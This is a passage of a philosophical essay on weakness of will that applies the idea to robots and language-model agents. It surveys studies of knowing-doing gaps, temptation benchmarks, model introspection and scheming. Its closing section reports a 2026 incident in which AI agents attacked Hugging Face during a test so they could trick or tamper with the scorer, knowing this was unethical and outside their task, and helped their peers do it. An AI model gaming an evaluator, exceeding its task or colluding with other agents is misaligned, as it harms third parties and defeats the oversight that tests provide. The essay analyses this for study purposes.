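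The philosopher Raimo Tuomela raises a different objection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose a man wants to air a room, intends to open the window and opens it. Weakness of will could have stopped him but didn't. Tuomela argues that in this case the man's desires, beliefs and intention were together sufficient to cause his action. He allows that the man still has to monitor what he is doing, because things can go wrong at any point. If he is right, an action can fail at the second and third gaps, but its causes are not always insufficient there. A robot that checks its position as it crosses a courtyard can fail at similar points.

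### When the brain hides the causes

Even if people experience the gap, processes in the brain might determine every decision. Searle illustrates this with the myth of Paris, who has to award a golden apple to one of three goddesses, each of whom offers him a bribe. Suppose Paris learns nothing new between starting to think about his choice and handing the apple to Aphrodite. If the total state of his brain at the start was enough to determine its state at the end, he had no free will in Searle's sense, even if the choice seemed open to him.

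Searle thinks the brain is probably deterministic, though he says nobody knows yet. Some people believe experiments have already settled the matter. Benjamin Libet and others asked people to press a button whenever they chose and to note when they decided to press it. Activity in a motor area of the brain rose 200 to 300 milliseconds before the reported time of their decision. Searle replies that the subjects had already agreed to press the button at some point, so the activity may just have been preparation, and that they could still change their minds. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that sufficient causes were absent.

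His main argument against determinism in the brain is evolutionary. Conscious decision-making takes a lot of energy and years of child-rearing. If the brain's earlier states already determined the outcome, he argues, the experience of weighing open alternatives would make no difference, and it would be odd for natural selection to preserve something so demanding and useless.

Sanchez answers that this confuses free will with consciousness and with rational calculation. Planning and drawing inferences have fairly clear advantages, even if the planning is deterministic. The delivery robot supports him, because its comparison is deterministic but still useful. Without it, the robot might cross the courtyard in the rain. Searle could reply that he was asking about the experience of deliberating, not the calculation. It is unclear why deliberating should feel like anything, but that is a puzzle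 about consciousness. Sufficient causes in the brain would not show that deliberation is useless.

### What would still separate people from the robot

If the brain is deterministic, neither Paris nor the delivery robot has a real gap of the kind Searle describes. Paris still has the experience of one, though the robot presumably does not. Searle would not regard that experience as enough for free will, and his imagined conscious robot would have it too. He also rejects the view that free will is compatible with determinism, saying it changes the subject to how we use the word "free". McCarthy accepts that view, so he sees the remaining differences between people and programs as mostly matters of degree.

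Some of those differences are large. McCarthy points out that the usual chess program scores each move and compares only the scores, whereas a person compares the consequences in detail. People also think about their set of options as a whole. Chess players call a position "cramped" if it offers few safe moves, and may try to cramp an opponent without any other plan. A man may drive to work instead of cycling so that he can go shopping on the way home if he feels like it. People sometimes want fewer options, as when they make a promise because they fear changing their minds. The delivery robot does none of this, though McCarthy wanted robots to know about their choices and sometimes seek more of them.

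People can also reconsider what counts as a drawback. A technician sets the weight the robot gives to battery use, and the robot does not check whether that weight is sensible. A man who hates getting wet may decide that this is silly and walk through the rain. Engineers could write a program that revised its own weights, but it would need a standard for judging them, and that standard would have to come from somewhere. The man's standards also came from somewhere, many of them probably from his parents. But getting wet was unpleasant for him before he applied any standard to it, and nothing in the robot's calculation is unpleasant for the robot. This unpleasantness is close to the interest that Jonas thought must come between sensing and moving, and a better method of comparing routes would not give it to the robot.

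## The language-model agent: when stated judgement and action come apart

The delivery robot could not act against its own comparison, because the rule that scored the routes also picked one. A language model has no such rule. It is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Engineers turn it into an agent by treating some of the text it writes as commands. They may ask it to think step by step and finish with a line such as "ACTION=green", which a separate program reads and carries out.

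In the program with a stored goal, a fixed instruction made the machine do whatever would achieve the goal according to its beliefs. A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a sentence in its prompt, such as an instruction to earn as much reward as possible. It then writes its reasoning, which becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards, including the action. Training makes the action likely to fit the reasoning but does not guarantee it, so the agent can write reasoning that favours green and then write "ACTION=red" without any malfunction.

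The reasoning can still affect the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at various points and forced it to choose a direction. When they replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed the replacement. The written reasoning was therefore a real intermediate step, and on that reading G3 is false of this agent. It is harder to establish that such an agent can act against its own judgement.

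### Pressing the familiar button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model has the knowledge it needs but does not act on it. The team, from JKU Linz and Google DeepMind, used bandit tasks, named after slot machines. A player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each with its own average payout. The player has to balance pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more.

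One well-known method, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score. In a standard version,

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. A sample prompt in the paper lists five presses, which would give these scores:

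| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.79 | 1.29 |
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Yellow | 0 | none yet | unlimited | highest |

The method presses yellow next, because the bonus has no limit when n is 0. A greedy player would press red, which has the highest score among the buttons already tried.

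Schmied's team asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion adjustable parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games. In 87 per cent of its rationales, the button with the highest score was the right one. But when the rationale was right, the model pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and made the greedy choice 58 per cent of the time. (The introduction to the paper puts the greedy share at 64 per cent. The other two figures may be shares of all presses, in which case the model followed its correct reasoning about 24 per cent of the time.)

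The greedy choice can differ from the best choice only when the model has never pressed the top-scoring button. So in most of these failures, the model gave a new button the top score but pressed a familiar one. Avoiding one button can count as many failures in a single game, because an untried button keeps the top score until the model presses it. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it almost matched the UCB method. The 21 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that Gemma2 27B avoided new buttons, but weaker evidence that it generally failed to act on what it had worked out.

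Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller versions of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning and button presses. Both models' rewards came closer to the best possible. The smallest model tried more of the buttons, and more still when it earned an extra point for each new one. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. It clearly encouraged exploration, but the 87 and 21 per cent figures come from the 27-billion-parameter version, so we don't know how often that model would follow its reasoning after the same training.

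### Whether newer models repeat the result

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on a leading model of 2026. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from about the same generation as Gemma2. The model's reasoning was right in 13.7 per cent of steps, and it acted on the right answer in 41.6 per cent of those. Guessing would pick the right button a third of the time, so this model seems to have had little knowledge that it failed to use.

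The most relevant evidence on newer models comes from Wang (2026), *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner played Texas Hold'em. When the models stated their decision on a separate line, they acted differently only 0.7, 1.8 and 1.4 per cent of the time respectively. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", put the mismatch at 26 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Gemini. Most of these mismatches were false positives, because models mention several options before settling on one.

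Wang found more mismatches between the model's reasoning and its stated decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated that it had a 42 per cent chance of winning and needed only 16.7 per cent to justify calling. Under a rule it had just restated, it should have raised if its chance of winning was more than 5 percentage points above the chance it needed. It decided to call instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength", and then called. Haiku misapplied the rule in this way 218 times in the main test, and 99.5 per cent of those errors were too cautious. In a further test, telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

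Schmied's team compared the scores directly with the button pressed, so their figures do not show whether Gemma2 drew the wrong conclusion from its scores or drew the right one and ignored it. If it resembled Haiku, it drew the wrong conclusion. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) raises a different worry about earlier evidence for the gap. It argues that we can measure how much the gap harms an agent's performance only by comparing the agent with a reference player that lacks the same information. The bandit test seems to do this, since the UCB method uses only the rewards the model has seen.

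### A test of temptation

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, applies the term "akrasia" directly to language models and proposes an Akrasia Benchmark to measure it. The benchmark puts each question to a model under four conditions:

- Baseline: the plain question, such as what the capital of France is.
- Synonym: the same question in other words.
- Temporal: the same question after a filler passage of about 250 tokens (words or parts of words).
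- Temptation: the question with some pressure towards a wrong answer, such as "Many people say it's London", a decoy among multiple-choice answers, or "It's not Paris, is it?"

A model makes an akratic slip if it answers a question correctly at baseline but incorrectly under another condition. Yang excludes questions that the model gets wrong at baseline, since those errors may come from a lack of knowledge. The synonym and temporal conditions help separate the effect of temptation from random variation and distraction.

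The 132 questions covered facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct, shown as a range where it differed across four ways of generating the model's words.

| Model | Synonym | Temporal | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 |

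Temptation had some effect on all three models, but only Llama often gave in to it. In a wider comparison of model sizes, larger models were better at resisting claims about what many people say, but slightly worse on the negative question. The study is preliminary, and its sole author calls the measure coarse and "way too simplistic" and the questions too easy. The models were small or already dated when the paper appeared.

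These slips also may not show weakness of will, because a model that switches to "London" after reading that many people say so may have treated the remark as evidence. A person who did the same would be gullible rather than weak-willed. To meet Davidson's definition, the model would have to answer "London" while judging that "Paris" was the better answer, and the benchmark does not test for this.

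Yang also asked 11 models whether, all things considered, scheming is the best course of action. All of them answered no, although an earlier OpenAI study had found behaviour resembling scheming in several of them. This is closer to a conflict between judgement and action. However, people who sincerely condemn lying sometimes decide that a particular lie is for the best, and tell it. A model that condemns scheming in general could likewise judge it best in a particular test.

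### Committing to an unpredictable answer

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models to act as an analyst whose client wants to know whether a price will rise over ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The model could give a probability, search the web for more information, or decline on the grounds that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment and varied what the model was given beforehand.

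| What the model saw | Share of cases in which it committed |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel about something else | 3.5% |

In a related experiment, Aggarwal replaced all the panel's numbers with false but plausible ones, and models committed almost as often, in 36.8 per cent of cases compared with 37.6 per cent with the real panel.

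The models could identify the question as unpredictable. When Aggarwal instructed them to classify it before acting, they classified it as unknowable 90 per cent of the time, even with the full panel. After doing so, they committed in only 4 of 910 cases (0.4 per cent). With the full panel, the instruction to classify cut commitment from 54.0 to 10.2 per cent, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6 per cent.

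Aggarwal concludes that the judgement is present but that the process that decides between acting and declining does not use it. It is simpler to say that the models could have made the judgement but hadn't. They would then resemble the delivery robot that repeats last week's route across a wet courtyard without comparing the routes again. Once the models wrote down the judgement, they almost always acted on it, which is the opposite of weakness of will.

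Aggarwal's attempt to train the fault away supports the simpler description. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, after which it never committed on the original market questions. But this restraint failed when the response format left the model no room to reason.

It is also unclear whether committing contradicted the models' judgement. A model that answers "52 per cent" has committed by Aggarwal's definition, even though its answer is close to even odds. Even with the full panel, the stated probabilities were on average only 7.7 points away from 50. If only answers at least 15 points away from 50 count, the figure of 54.0 per cent falls to 7.5 per cent. The panel seems to have made models answer much more often but with only slightly more confidence.

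The averages also combine very different models. In the experiment with false numbers, four of the 12 models never committed, three nearly always did, and the panel's effect came almost entirely from three Claude models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.8, committed in 12.5 per cent of cases with the real panel present and 86.1 per cent in another set of questions. The study is a preprint by one author, so it needs repeating, but if that difference is real, the tendency to commit depends heavily on the details of the prompt.

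### Weakness of will or two outputs?

The woman who stays in bed after her alarm rings still thinks it would be better to get up. In Yang's benchmark, and in Aggarwal's comparison of models that had and had not classified the question, the judgement and the contrary answer come from different prompts. A search engine also returns different results for different queries, and we don't call that weakness of will. Without evidence that the first judgement persisted when the model gave the second answer, we can say only that the two outputs disagree.

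This explanation works less well for the button game, because the text Gemma2 used to produce its choice included its scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the knowing-doing gap as a fault in carrying out a procedure. On this account, language models work by a form of associative memory and were not designed to track the values of variables step by step. An ordinary program that runs the steps for them avoids the problem. If so, the model is like someone who adds up a column of figures correctly but copies down the wrong total, a slip that involves no conflict between judgement and desire.

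A mere copying error should not favour one kind of button, however, and Gemma2 favoured the ones it had already tried. Haiku's errors at poker leaned heavily towards caution. Both models were therefore biased in a particular direction, but a habit picked up from their training text could produce such a bias without any temptation. The warm bed is a temptation because the woman wants to stay in it, and neither study shows that the model wanted anything comparable.

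Haiku's poker hand is perhaps the closest example of the split Davidson described between weighing the reasons and reaching an outright conclusion. Haiku's rule and numbers favoured raising, but it concluded that it should call. This fits Davidson's account only if the rule expressed Haiku's view of all the reasons. Haiku may also have counted the weakness of the hand as a reason not to raise, in which case it acted on its overall judgement and perhaps played badly.

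### A word placed in the model's mouth

Davidson's definition also requires the agent to act intentionally. Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes a relevant experiment. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as though the model had written it. When asked whether it had meant the word, the model said it was an accident.

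The researchers then changed the model's internal activity. They find a concept's pattern by recording the activity that a prompt involving the concept produces, then subtracting the activity that a comparison prompt produces. They added the pattern for "bread" at a point before the inserted word. The conversation's text stayed the same, but the model now accepted "bread" as intentional.

The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looked. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest signs of this ability. The researchers stress that such self-knowledge is highly unreliable in current models and depends on context.

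The experiment also shows how a model can be wrong about its intentions. The model had not meant to write "bread", but it accepted the word as its own because researchers had inserted a representation of the concept into its earlier activity. Such a representation is not an intention, since a person can think about bread without meaning to mention it. When a model accepts a word as its own, we can infer at most that something in its earlier activity matched the word.

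A model's denials need checking too. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied that anyone had planted a concept, while its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting one. Giving it accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only a small rise in false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detect planted concepts best when they act as the assistant that their later training produced, and inferred that this training largely brings out the ability. So asking Gemma2 whether it meant to press the familiar button would not establish whether it did, though changing its earlier activity might show what its answer depended on.

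### Evidence of a lasting judgement

A model in the button game might write that yellow is best and then press red. To call this weakness of will, we need evidence that it still judged yellow to be best when it pressed red. One sign would be a stable judgement, meaning that the model favours yellow however we word the question, and whether we ask before or after it presses, as long as it learns nothing new about the buttons. A model that starts each conversation afresh could still pass this test, because its training might give it the same judgement every time.

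The judgement should also affect more than one sentence of reasoning. We could check whether the model recommends yellow to another player, expects yellow to pay more, and presses yellow when red is unavailable. If it does all this and still presses red when it can, an arithmetic mistake is a poor explanation. We would then look for what makes it press red. Removing that cause should make the model press yellow without changing its advice.

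A further sign would be taking precautions, as a woman does when she puts her alarm clock across the room because she knows she will want to stay in bed. If a model asked the researchers to disable the red button before the game, and then pressed it when they had not, that would be better evidence of a lasting judgement than a disagreement between two answers.

Researchers could also look inside the model, as Okcu and colleagues did with their grid-world agent. Before the agent reasoned, they could tell from its internal activity whether it was carrying the key. In three cases it walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked. This looks like knowledge without action, but the agent gave those reports in response to separate queries, and editing its internal activity during reasoning gave the researchers only limited control over what it did. A model may not use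 all the information that researchers can read from it. To show that it does use a particular internal state, they would need to show that changing that state changes the model's advice, its predictions, and its choices when nothing tempts it.

### Inferring what moved the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, agents running OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

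They based this on the agents' own writing, including about 1,300 transcripts with their reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the investigators analysed the reasons for joining the attack that agents gave in their reasoning. The most common was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This fits the circumstances, because many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible and so had less reason to look for real solutions.

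Ascribing a motive is more useful here than it was for the blue-shooting robot, because a fixed rule explained everything that robot did. The aim of understanding the scorer connects many different actions by hundreds of agents and helps to explain why they preferred certain information. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

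An agent's written reasons may also fail to show what caused its choice. In the grid world, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. In 99.87 per cent of the 753 decisions that the model announced in its reasoning, its preference had settled before the announcement. Some of what it wrote afterwards may have justified a choice it had already made. However, the model's choices changed when researchers replaced its reasoning, so the reasoning did affect what it chose. Written reasons are evidence of a motive, as they are with people, but they can be incomplete or wrong.

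Wijk and colleagues also report that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. This need not be weakness of will, because someone who knowingly breaks a rule for an aim they consider more important is not acting against their overall judgement. The agents thought that helping the group cheat would be broadly useful, and they tended to help their "peers". They may also have used "unethical" in the way Hare described, to mean only that other people would call it so. We would find weakness of will in the records only if an agent had concluded that staying out was better, all things considered, and then joined.

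A better test of METR's explanation would be to tell the agents exactly how the scorer worked and see whether they became less likely to attack Hugging Face. If their behaviour did not change, curiosity about the scorer would be a poor explanation for it. The investigators could not run this test on the main model involved because they had no access to it.
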